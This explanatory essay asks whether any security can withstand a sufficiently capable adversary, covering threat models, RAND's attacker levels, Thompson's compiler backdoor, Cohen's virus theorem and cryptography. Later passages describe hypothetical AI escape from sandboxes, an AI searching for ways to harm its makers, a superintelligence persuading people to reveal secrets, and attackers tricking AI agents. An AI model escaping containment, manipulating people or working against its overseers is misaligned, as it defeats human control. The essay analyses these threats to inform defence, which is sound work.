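# Whether any security is adequate against a sufficiently capable adversary, and what deterrence can achieve

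## What it means to be secure against an adversary

Computer security is the protection of computers, and of the information and machinery they control, against deliberate misuse. An adversary is any person, group, state or AI system that deliberately tries to break a system's security. Reliability engineers deal with accidents, while security engineers have to deal with adversaries who look for weak spots. The computer scientist Butler Lampson points out in *Computer Security in the Real World* that software with many satisfied users often contains thousands of bugs, because ordinary use takes it through very few of its possible states. Attackers try to force the software into states that ordinary use doesn't reach.

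Security specialists disagree about whether any system can withstand an adversary with enough skill, money and time, and about how well fear of consequences can deter attacks that defences would not stop. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different adversaries in mind.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model states what a defender is protecting, from whom, and what that adversary can do. In the university course *Introduction to Computer Security* (Obaido, 2022), the defender first decides which assets to protect and which of their properties to preserve, usually secrecy (who can read the information), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether it is there when needed). The defender then identifies the attackers, their capabilities and motives, and the kinds of attack to prevent. After that, the defender asks where the system is weak, how likely a successful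 attack is, how much harm it would do, and which countermeasures are worth their cost.

Engineers have to choose which attackers to defend against. In *Who Is the Opponent?*, Ross Anderson (2020) argues that they can design some components, especially cryptography, to resist every reasonable adversary, but that a complex real-world system built to withstand every conceivable attack would cost too much or do too little to be useful. He also says engineers should ask how certain their threat assessment is and how it might change over the system's lifetime.

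Take one laptop, which holds its owner's work files and which the owner uses for banking.

A thief who takes a laptop on a train wants to sell the hardware. He has little technical skill but can keep the machine for as long as he likes. The owner loses the price of the laptop and, if the disk is readable, control of everything on it, which can be the larger loss. Anderson mentions a British naval officer whose laptop, lost in 2008, held personal details of 600,000 recruits and unsuccessful applicants. Disk encryption, which scrambles the drive until someone enters the right password, and a recent backup address nearly all of this.

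A criminal group can attack the laptop remotely by emailing the owner malicious software as an attachment. Disk encryption doesn't help, because the software runs while the owner is logged in and the disk is unlocked. Anderson describes banking malware that waits until the user logs on to a bank it recognises, makes payments to accounts the gang can empty, and hides the payments from the user. Other gangs install ransomware, let it scramble days or weeks of backups, and then demand bitcoin. A recent backup was enough against the thief but may fail here. The owner now needs to update software promptly, be wary of attachments, and keep an older backup that the laptop cannot reach.

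An intelligence service may care more about the owner's conversations than about the files. Leaked documents from American agencies, which Anderson summarises, describe tools that turn a laptop into a room microphone and tools that infect firmware, the low-level software beneath the operating system, where they are hard to remove. A service can also exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Disconnecting the laptop from every network creates an air gap, but one of the tools in the leaked documents crosses air gaps by infecting thumb drives. American agents have opened shipments of network equipment bound for export, added surveillance implants and resealed the boxes with factory seals. They can also read a screen from the monitor's electromagnetic emissions, which are an example of a side channel, a route by which a system unintentionally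 leaks information.

Whether a laptop is secure depends on the adversary. If its owner carefully encrypts it, updates it and backs it up, it is secure against a thief, fairly secure against a criminal gang, and vulnerable to an intelligence service.

### Secure and adequately secure

Almost nothing is secure by an absolute standard. Lampson, writing when half a billion people were online, judged that a determined and competent attacker could destroy most of the information on almost any computer in service, or steal it from any machine on a network. He adds that houses and shops are not secure by this standard either. People accept this because they weigh the cost of protection against the risk of loss, which he defines as the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by its probability. If a burglary would cost a household £2,000 to put right and has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a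 given year, the risk is £20 a year. An alarm contract at £500 a year would then cost more than it saved, even if it prevented every burglary. Safe deposit boxes offer much stronger protection, since banks have had a century to learn how to make them with steel, concrete, time locks and multiple keys, but people rent them only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace.

Security is adequate against a particular adversary when the remaining risk is acceptable given what is at stake. The answer can change with the adversary or the stakes. A household's front door is adequate against a passing burglar, but not if there is a Vermeer in the hall. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how AI companies could protect their research methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) frame their analysis around what an organisation would need to secure a given asset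 against an adversary of a given capability. They leave the organisation to judge whether the asset is worth the expense.

The household calculation rests on two assumptions that become less reliable as the stakes rise. The first is that an attack is unlikely. Lampson says burglary is unlikely largely because burglars fear punishment, and he notes that there are no police or courts to call on in matters of national security. The second is that the victim can pay to recover from a loss. This is true of a stolen television, but not of a secret that an adversary has copied.

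### Classes of adversary

Anderson sorts adversaries into four classes by motive. Spies are governments acting for reasons of state, and their activities range from wiretapping to sabotage. Crooks mainly want money, and since about 2005 they have worked through underground markets in which one gang writes the malware, another harvests bank credentials and a third turns them into cash. Geeks are researchers who look for flaws out of curiosity or conscience, or for fame or payment, and often report them so that the maker can fix them. The fourth class, which Anderson calls the swamp, includes online mobs, school bullies, stalkers and violent former partners, who abuse people more than property. The largest service companies have to worry about all four classes, while most firms and individuals face only some of them.

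A defender can infer from an adversary's motive what it will go after, but much less about how capable it is. The computer scientist James Mickens divides adversaries by capability into just two classes, the Mossad and everyone else. Capability also spreads between classes. Anderson warns that spies' tools tend to reach criminals sooner or later, and they certainly reach other spies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue to break into Windows machines, and a Chinese gang had it by March 2016. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017, and two months later Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, a destructive worm aimed at Ukraine that cost the shipping company Maersk $300 million. A shipping company could sensibly have left the NSA out of its threat model in 2015, but that model would have been wrong by 2017, even though the NSA never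 took an interest in the company.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

AI developers have a particular reason to measure attackers' capability more finely, because their most valuable asset is a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, but anyone who copies the weights of such a model can run it for a tiny fraction of that, without the developer's restrictions. The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five levels of operational capacity (OC) for attackers and a matching security level (SL) for each.

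| Attacker | What the operation amounts to | Who runs such operations | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
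| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and more access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several trades, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
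| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most of these |

On both scales, each level includes those below it. An OC4 attacker can do everything an OC3 attacker can, and an organisation at SL4 also has the protections of SL1 to SL3. The thief on the train belongs roughly at OC1, the criminal group at OC2 or OC3, and the intelligence service at OC4, or at OC5 if the laptop's owner is important enough to justify one of the handful of operations at that level.

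RAND's definitions use "likely" for the lower security levels but "could plausibly be claimed" for SL5. RAND said that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements meant to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

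A state that has already built its tools and its stock of zero-days pays far less for its next operation than the scale's budgets suggest, so an owner cannot conclude that a target worth $5 million is safe from an attacker whose operations are rated at $10 million. RAND's estimates of which attacks are feasible also concern only a single operation, and RAND cautions that the odds of success rise when many are likely. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, spread over all their targets.

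### Five defensive strategies

Faced with any of these adversaries, a defender has a fairly short menu. Lampson lists five strategies:

- Isolate: keep everybody out. A family keeps its jewellery in a safe deposit box; an organisation keeps a computer off every network. This gives the best security and prevents most useful work.
- Exclude: keep the bad people out and let the others in. A front door with a lock does this, and so does a firewall, which filters the traffic entering and leaving a network.
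- Restrict: let the bad people in but stop them doing damage. A jeweller admits any customer and locks the display cases. A browser can run a web page's code in a sandbox, a confined space with no access to the user's files.
- Recover: undo the damage. Backups do for files what a spare key does for a lost one. They restore integrity and availability and do nothing for secrecy.
- Punish: catch the bad people and prosecute them. Shops have cameras and the police; computer systems have audit logs, which record who did what.

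Isolating, excluding and restricting all depend on some mechanism being correct. Security engineers call that mechanism the trusted computing base. It consists of the hardware, software and settings that must all be correct for the system to be secure. The more the defender promises, the larger the trusted computing base becomes and the more places there are to make a mistake. In one of Lampson's examples, an office wants its machines to reach only the web and to accept no incoming connections. Only the firewall has to be correct for that. If the office also forbids anyone to run downloaded software, the trusted computing base grows to include the browser and its settings.

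### Two kinds of deterrence

Deterrence influences an adversary's decision whether to attack. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by making a later penalty likely and severe enough. Deterrence by denial discourages it by making the attack require too many resources or by making it too unlikely to succeed.

A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Lampson's criminal weighs the value of the gain against the cost of punishment multiplied by its probability. Add the chance of success and the cost of trying, and a calculating adversary attacks when

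p × V − C > q × F

where p is the chance of success, V the value of the prize, C the cost of the attempt, q the chance of punishment and F the weight of the penalty. Say a stolen laptop fetches £300, the thief succeeds nine times in ten, the attempt costs him £10 of effort, and he faces a 5 per cent chance of a penalty he would pay £2,000 to avoid. The left side is £260, the right side £100, and he steals it. A cable that cuts his chance of success to three in ten brings the left side down to £80, and he walks on: denial. Cameras that raise his chance of punishment to 15 per cent bring the right side up to £300, with the same result: punishment.

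Deterrence by punishment requires the defender to identify the attacker and have some way of reaching them. In December 2019 American investigators named and indicted the people behind the Zeus and Dridex banking malware, whom they accused of stealing some $100 million, but Anderson reports that they remained at liberty in Russia. In the formula, q was close to zero for them even though they had been identified. Deterrence by denial doesn't require the defender to identify or reach the attacker, but it works only if the adversary knows or suspects that the defence is there. A hidden defence may stop an attack without discouraging anyone from trying. Both kinds of deterrence assume that the adversary makes a calculation something like this one, has something to lose, and has a limited desire for the prize.

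### Four answers

There are four competing views on whether any security is adequate against a sufficiently capable adversary. The first is that an attacker with enough skill, money and time will get into any system, so defences stop only weaker attackers. The second is that engineers can make some parts of a system, such as a good cipher or a small program mathematically proved correct, unbreakable within stated assumptions, however capable the attacker is. The third is that ordinary security has never depended on stopping determined attackers, and works because most people who could attack expect to end up worse off if they do. The fourth is that defenders should assume someone will break in, and build systems that limit what the intruder can take or damage and keep working afterwards.

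## The view that no defence holds against a capable enough attacker

Mickens (2014) states this view bluntly in a comic essay, *This World of Ours*. He complains that the threat models in security papers read like soap-opera scripts, with villains whose powers are fantastic but oddly limited, and he replaces them with two cases, in which the adversary either is or is not the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. People with any other adversary will probably be fine if they choose a good password and ignore emails from dubious addresses. If the adversary is the Mossad, Mickens says, the target will die and can do nothing about it. Using HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, won't help, because in his example the agency kills the target by replacing his phone with a piece of uranium shaped like one.

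Mickens adds a table of three threats to a person's email account. The first is a former partner who breaks in and publishes embarrassing messages, for which he recommends a strong password. The second is organised criminals who break in and send spam in the owner's name, for which he recommends a strong password and some common sense about links. The third is the Mossad, for which he jokingly suggests magical amulets, or faking one's own death and moving into a submarine, though he expects neither to work.

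Mickens uses the jokes to complain about researchers' priorities. Then at Microsoft's research laboratory, he wanted an automatic way to generate strong, memorable passwords, and he found other researchers busy with remote attacks on pacemakers. He also accuses them of assuming away the hard parts. Many papers begin by supposing that a public key infrastructure exists, meaning a dependable system for establishing who owns which encryption key, although building one is extremely difficult in practice. Other researchers want programmers to label every variable in a program by how sensitive its contents are. Mickens predicts that programmers who want to get the program to compile and go home will give every variable the most permissive label.

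Mickens's complaint about passwords would stand even if he were wrong about the Mossad, because it requires only that simple precautions stop common attacks and that researchers neglect them. His table suggests a stronger conclusion, that nothing between a good password and a submarine is worth having. That conclusion depends on there being no adversaries between common attackers and the Mossad, but RAND's scale includes many, such as crime syndicates and most state operations. When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier reposted part of the essay as *Mickens on Security* (2015) on his blog, Schneier on Security, one reader replied that the distinction would blur because current and former intelligence staff could make a lot of money selling their techniques. Two years later, a leak made the NSA exploit EternalBlue available to other attackers.

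Mickens, by then a Harvard professor, returned to the subject in 2026 on a panel about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. According to Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, he said that attackers "only have to win once in some sense", while defenders have to win all the time, and that this worried him about agents in particular. He said AI changes the threat model because a person outside a data centre can send commands to the code running inside it and try to trick that code into doing harm. His 2014 advice relied on a user who could learn which emails to ignore, but an agent that reads the emails for the user has to make that judgement itself. Mickens also imagined firewalls that automatically trace an intruder and strike back, and feared they would end up like high-frequency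 trading, with algorithms reacting to one another too fast for anybody to step in.

Schneier holds a more sober version of the view in *Sony Made It Easy, but Any of Us Could Get Hacked* (Schneier on Security, 2014), written after hackers, presumably working for North Korea, stole and published Sony's private emails and salary details. He argues that attackers with no particular target move on when they meet better protection than the neighbours have. In his view, a highly skilled attacker who wants one particular company doesn't move on, so the company's security has to beat the attacker's skill, and often it doesn't. His evidence comes from penetration testers, who are paid to attack networks to find out whether they can get in. He says they always succeed when they mount a full assault.

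This is decent evidence about corporate networks, although Schneier does not give the number of tests, their budgets or the kinds of system tested. Sony is a poor test case because, according to *Sony Pictures, Lax Security, and Passwords*, the company had been extraordinarily careless for years, especially with passwords, and a fairly simple attack kit was enough to do enormous damage. At a conference a few months later, Schneier said, "Against a motivated and skilled attacker, we just don't know how to defend," as quoted in Schneier on Security's *What Bruce Schneier Learned from the Sony Breach*. This is narrower than the view people draw from it, because it describes the state of the art, which can change. Showing that no defence could ever hold requires a more general argument.

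### One way in

The most familiar general argument is that the attacker needs one way in, while the defender has to close all of them.

Attackers have an advantage partly because they can search for the rare inputs that make a program fail. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, illustrates this with a program that accepts 1,000 bytes of input. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of causing trouble, and trying a billion random inputs a second would not be expected to find a bad one before the end of the universe. But an adversary who understands the program can start from the misbehaviour he wants and work back to an input that produces it. The owner can therefore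 learn very little from years of trouble-free service about how the program will fare under attack.

The attacker also gains from the number of flaws in software. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson imagines an attacker called Paddy and a defender called Brian, who has ten million hours of testing a year. After a year Paddy has found one flaw and Brian has found 100,000. But the software has about a million flaws, so there is a 90 per cent chance that Brian hasn't found Paddy's. If Paddy finds a second, the chance that he holds at least one Brian doesn't know about rises to 99 per cent. After ten years Brian will have found Paddy's original flaw, but by then Paddy will have nine more. Anderson adds that Brian will have sent in so many bug reports that the software's maker has stopped reading them.

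Anderson concludes that an attacker of very moderate means can break anything large and complex, provided the software contains enough flaws for different testers to find different ones. Paddy, the attacker in his example, finds one flaw in a million each year. If the program had only 100 flaws, each just as hard to find, he would wait 10,000 years on average for his first. Smaller programs help the defender much more than extra testing does. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky gives the example of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. It does less than a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does, because its developers could not review that much code with the care they insist on.

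Incentives may also help explain the million flaws. Anderson's larger thesis in the same paper is that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. If software makers had to pay for the harm their flaws caused, they might ship fewer of them.

### How likely a breach is

The one-way-in argument is often put as a calculation. Suppose that a network has 1,000 ways in, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting an attacker through in a given year. The defence on each one is very good on its own, failing on average once in a thousand years. If the defences fail independently, the chance that all of them hold for a year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of a breach is about 63 per cent. Over five years, the chance of avoiding a breach is less than 1 per cent.

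The result depends mostly on the assumption that the ways in are independent. In every row of the table below, each of the 1,000 ways in has the same 0.1 per cent chance of success over the long run, and only the relation between them changes.

| How the 1,000 ways in are related | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|
| Each succeeds or fails independently | 63% |
| They fall into ten independent groups of 100, and each group succeeds or fails as a whole | 1% |
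| All succeed or fail together | 0.1% |
| A strong attacker comes one year in a hundred and has a 10% chance at each way in, independently; nobody succeeds in other years | 1% overall, and almost 100% in the year the attacker comes |
| Exactly one works each year, and the defender can't tell which | 100% |

So the same 0.1 per cent is consistent with a breach once in a thousand years and with a breach every year. Real networks usually fall somewhere between the first row and the third, because their ways in share software, administrators and passwords. For such a network 63 per cent is too high, but a flaw that opens one way in may also open many of the others.

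The fourth row comes closest to what Mickens and Schneier have in mind. The risk in an average year is 1 per cent, so the owner may reasonably call the system secure, but an owner who knows that the strong attacker is coming this year should expect to lose.

The calculation also bears on whether partial repairs are worth making. If the owner closes 950 of 1,000 independent ways in and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of a breach falls from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. One member of a security mailing list argued that removing 95 per cent of the holes might make a system effectively secure, since the other 5 per cent would not be worth an attacker's time. Another answered that somebody with a working exploit gets in with certainty, whatever the percentage. FitzGerald (2011), in reply, thought both were more or less right. An opportunist probably gives up, but a determined attacker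 moves all his effort to the remaining 50 holes, so the chance of getting in through each one no longer stays at 0.1 per cent.

### Going around the defence

A strong attacker does not need to defeat a defence that he can avoid. If defences tend to fail together, several layers at one entry point protect it less than if they failed independently, because an attacker who gets through one layer is more likely to get through the rest. The same tendency may help a defender whose system has many entry points, because it lowers the chance that at least one of them fails.

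In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer worries that somebody will read a file of passwords, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. Then he encrypts that key, hides the second key, and goes on until there are seven. If a thief had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each key, he would get all seven one time in ten million. But a thief who has reached the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which gives him the other five too, so his real chance may be close to 10 per cent. MIRI's dialogue compares such defences to a tower that its owner keeps building higher while the enemy walks around it. The code that hides the fourth key may even contain the flaw that lets the thief in.

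Yudkowsky still thinks defence is worthwhile, and recommends that the computer store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the whole file still doesn't learn what to type. The owner no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk, so an attacker has one fewer assumption to break. In the dialogue, the security professional says that if a system really has no way to misbehave, it doesn't matter that the enemy has an IQ of 160 and the designer 140. Good ciphers and small programs that have been mathematically proved correct are the best candidates for defences of this kind.

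One strong component does not make a whole system strong. Even if a password is well hashed, an attacker may read it from the computer's memory just after the user types it, or guess it because she chose "password". He may also bribe an administrator. American agents have intercepted network equipment in the post, which gets around a great deal of good cryptography.

An attacker's ability to get around a component doesn't show that the component was useless, because the attacker usually has to work harder than if it weren't there. Someone has to deliver the uranium phone, for example. Another reader of Schneier's blog argued that HTTPS may not protect a person whom an intelligence agency has singled out, but it stops the agency from reading everybody's traffic in bulk and forces it to go after targets one at a time.

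### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the computer runs. Reading the source is not enough to tell whether a program is safe. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), where he builds an attack in three stages.

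He starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and reproduce that as well.

He then considers a compiler written in the language it compiles, so that programmers use the old version to build the new one. Suppose they want the compiler to translate the symbol "\v" into character number 11, the vertical tab. They must first write the number 11 in the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. The installed compiler now translates the symbol correctly, so they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The source no longer contains the number, but each new compiler gets it from the one before.

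Thompson adds code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and mistranslates it, so that it accepts a password of his own as well as the user's. Anyone who read the compiler's source would spot this, so he adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into it, using the self-copying trick. He compiles this once, installs the binary, and deletes both pieces from the source. Readers will now find nothing wrong in the source of the compiler or the login program, but whenever they rebuild the compiler, the installed binary inserts both pieces into the new binary.

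Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not totally create themselves. He could equally have attacked an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode, and the lower the level, the harder the attack is to detect. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson has confirmed that he carried out the attack inside his own organisation. A small mistake in his code made the compiler's binary grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and a colleague noticed the growth.

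The lecture expanded what security engineers have to count as part of the trusted computing base, but it is weaker evidence that every system is open to attack. Thompson could plant his code because he had access to the compiler that everybody else used, and an outsider must first obtain the same access. The hidden code also has to recognise the programs it targets. Fred Cohen, who carried out the first formal studies of computer viruses, suggested in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen 1984) that defenders write a new login program and a new compiler so different from the old ones that the hidden code would not recognise them. Defenders can also use a second compiler from an unrelated source to build the suspect compiler from its published code. They then use the result to build the compiler again and compare the output with the suspect binary. If the build process is otherwise repeatable,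 a difference reveals the attack.

Both remedies still require trust. An owner who uses two compilers relies on no attacker having planted matching code in both. But the attacker now has to corrupt two independent organisations instead of one, and to have done so before the owner chose the second compiler. Taken literally, Thompson's moral would mean that no computer could be trusted, since nobody makes a whole computer alone. It rules out certainty, which adequate security doesn't require.

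### Cohen's proof about viruses

Cohen's result looks like the strongest support for the view because it is a theorem. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them, and proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and non-viruses.

Cohen's proof supposes that a detector, D, can correctly classify any program as a virus or harmless. Cohen then writes a program, CV, that runs D on CV and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing, so D is wrong. If D classifies CV as harmless, CV infects other programs, so D is wrong again. Therefore D cannot exist. Computer scientists call this problem undecidable.

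The computer scientist David Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, also shows that no program can detect every virus without error. He starts from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any program P can be built into a larger program that first runs P, redirecting everything it writes to a temporary copy of the disk so that P can't infect anything, and then infects a file. The larger program infects a file only if P stops. A perfect virus detector could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same method works for nearly any interesting question about what programs do.

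Cohen also had practical reasons for pessimism. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) describes testing viruses on real systems, taking care not to rely on programming mistakes. The viruses spread through sharing that the security policy allowed, so fixing every bug would not have stopped them.

Yet the theorem is much narrower than people take it to be. It rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but a correct answer about any chosen program is still possible. Cohen himself points out that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, though another virus can always fool that detector. In his example, a virus always begins with the line 1234567, and a simple check for that line stops it until the attacker changes the line to 123456.

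Evans adds further limits to the theorem. It allows a detector that is right nearly all the time, or even one that misses no viruses but sometimes raises a false alarm, as a detector that flagged every program would. The theorem also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. On a real computer, one could in principle run a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, but this is impractical because a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number some 39,000 digits long. More usefully, a defender can change a suspicious program without deciding whether it is a virus, for example by sending its output to a temporary disk.

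A defender can also choose which programs to judge. A power station that runs ten programs needs only ten correct answers, and its engineers can refuse to run anything they have not been able to check, though this makes the system less flexible. In the abstract of his original paper, Cohen (1984) lists the systems that could in principle be protected: those with no sharing, those that limit both sharing and how far information can pass from user to user, and those that cannot run general programs. He thought only the systems with limited sharing were of practical interest. His proof is a problem for anyone who wants to run whatever arrives from the internet and be certain that it is safe.

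### Routes that nobody has thought of

All these arguments concern attacks that somebody has described. An adversary much more capable than its defenders might use an attack they could not have described. This argument matters most for AI systems more capable than people, and Yudkowsky and other writers on AI safety have developed it furthest.

*Strong uncontainability* illustrates this view with a person from the tenth century who wonders how someone from the twentieth might cool a house. He could suggest building somewhere colder, or diverting a stream through the living room. He would not suggest an air conditioner, or expect one to work even if he saw the blueprint, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. An adversary is strongly uncontainable if it can use strategies like this, which its defenders would not recognise as effective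 even after seeing them. Defenders cannot block such a strategy by listing threats, because they would not know to include it.

*Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, points out that even a machine less capable overall than a person may surprise people by searching among options that they find hard to explore.

There are two main reasons to expect routes of attack that defenders have not foreseen. First, some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology is the leading example, since people keep discovering surprising ways to manipulate one another. Second, people in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth but could not foresee twentieth-century methods, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to have a complete list of nature's laws.

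Other domains leave much less room for surprise. Chemists know the rules of chemistry well enough to expect that no adversary, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Even a perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat someone who knows the basic strategy. But that limit applies only within the game, and every small, well-understood system is part of a larger world that is less well understood. Arbital describes a hypothetical computer that switches its own transistors to make a radio transmitter, reaches the internet, and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

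A defender therefore needs to know whether the connections between the two are few enough to understand. For an AI in a sandbox with no rich channel to the outside, *Strong uncontainability* does not settle whether the highest reasonable confidence that the sandbox holds would be nearer 20 per cent or 80 per cent. Its definition also requires the adversary to have access to the strategy as well as the ability to think of it. A twentieth-century engineer stranded in the tenth century would know how air conditioning works but would have no compressor, refrigerant or electricity supply.

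Some writers argue for the same conclusion from computer science. Yampolskiy connects the unpredictability of AI with Rice's theorem, the general result that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The gap is the same as in Cohen's case, since the theorem does not show that a particular AI in a particular sandbox is unpredictable in the respect that matters.

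The argument from unknown routes is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to be 99.9 per cent sure of containing an AI far more capable than people, but it is no reason to think that such an AI would almost certainly escape.

Yudkowsky's own response is to avoid creating the adversary. He argues that if an AI would hurt its makers as soon as it gained enough power, it is already searching for ways to hurt them. Its makers should build a system that never runs such a search, rather than rely on clever barriers to make the search fail. He also wants safeguards that don't depend on guessing how fast the system might improve. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked it, and use new abilities only after an operator has approved them. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* distinguishes this from ordinary computer security because the AI is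 not an adversary if everything goes right. An AI developer has some influence over its system's goals, whereas a bank has no such influence over burglars.

### From some adversary to this one

Suppose that for every system there is some possible adversary who could break it. Write B(a, s) for "adversary a can break system s". The premise is then

∀s ∃a B(a, s)

and people often hear it as

∃a ∀s B(a, s)

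which means that a single adversary can break every system. The second statement does not follow from the first. Every lock has a key that opens it, and nobody need have a key that opens every lock. One system might fall only to an agency with a spy in the right factory, and another only to a mathematician with an unpublished way of breaking a cipher.

The view also doesn't imply that some existing attacker can break a given system. It covers every possible adversary, including those with more computing power than anyone has built and knowledge that nobody has. If "sufficiently capable" just means capable enough to break this system, the view is true by definition and gives the system's owner no information. To make it informative, its holders have to name an adversary and a system and provide evidence about both, such as the penetration testers' record against corporate networks.

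An adversary who could break any one system may still be unable to break them all. RAND expects only a handful of operations at OC5, and a state that uses one against a rival's weapons laboratory cannot also use it against a shipping company. The state may therefore leave the company alone even if it could easily break in.

Time limits the attacker as well. One of Schneier's readers observed that Osama bin Laden survived for ten years as the chief target of the most advanced adversary in the world. The United States eventually found him, which fits the view that enough skill, money and time will defeat any defence. But many secrets don't need to be kept for that long. A company's security is good enough if its bid only has to stay secret until Friday and a rival would need until the following month to steal it.

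## The view that some defences can be made unbreakable

Some people think that a defence can be unbreakable even if the adversary is richer, more patient and more intelligent than the defender. They argue that arithmetic, logic and physics put some tasks beyond every adversary, and that engineers can build defences which nobody can break without doing one of those tasks. A good cipher, for example, could keep a company's bid secret for longer than the universe has existed, even though the company may need secrecy for only a few days.

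### Guessing a key

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, and an eavesdropper has to find the key to read it. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If an attacker can test 10¹⁸ keys a second, trying them all takes

2¹²⁸ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ years

which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average he finds the key halfway through. With a billion such machines he would still need about 11,000 years to try every key, and if the defender moved to 256-bit keys, the billion machines would need more than 10⁴² years. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and costs the defender almost nothing. In most of computer security the attacker has the easier job, but here the defender does.

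The figure assumes that the attacker can do no better than try one key after another. Nobody has proved this for any cipher in everyday use, but cryptographers believe it of the best ciphers because decades of attempts to find a serious shortcut have failed. The figure also assumes that the key is random. If software derives the key from one of the million most common passwords, the same machine finds it in a trillionth of a second. The figure assumes an ordinary computer, too. A large quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to search 2¹²⁸ keys in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps, which would take more than half a million years at a million steps a second but only 18 seconds at 10¹⁸ steps a second. With a 256-bit key, the quantum search would again take roughly 2¹²⁸ steps.

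One cipher, the one-time pad, doesn't depend on how fast anyone can compute. The sender shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by its own random number from 0 to 25, and the receiver, who has the same list of numbers, shifts the letters back. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts six scrambled letters. One list of numbers turns them into ATTACK and another turns them into RETIRE, and both lists are equally likely. In symbols, for any message m and scrambled text c,

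P(m | c) = P(m)

so the eavesdropper knows no more about the message than before, apart from its length and the fact that somebody sent it. The price is that the two parties must already share a secret list as long as everything they will ever say, and must never use any of it twice.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine Alice and Bob exchanging messages while a superintelligent AI called AIvan tries to read them. When AIvan can find stored keys, Alice and Bob take the keys offline. They then shield their equipment against stray radio signals and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. When AIvan may have invented new physics, they turn to the one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that limits like these could hold back a superintelligence. They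 do not claim perfect protection, and expect the defences mainly to slow AIvan down and make it easier to catch.

AIvan could still talk Bob into reading the message aloud. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion may fail and may expose the persuader, and that defenders can divide a secret among several people. The simplest way uses the same mathematics as the pad. To split a key between two people, the defenders give one of them a random string of the same length and the other the key scrambled with that string. Neither share alone carries any information about the key, so AIvan has to win over both people, which is harder but still possible.

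Lampson thinks cryptography misled people about computer security. A cipher does one small task, whereas programs do thousands, so being as certain about a program as about a cipher requires another method.

### Proving a program correct

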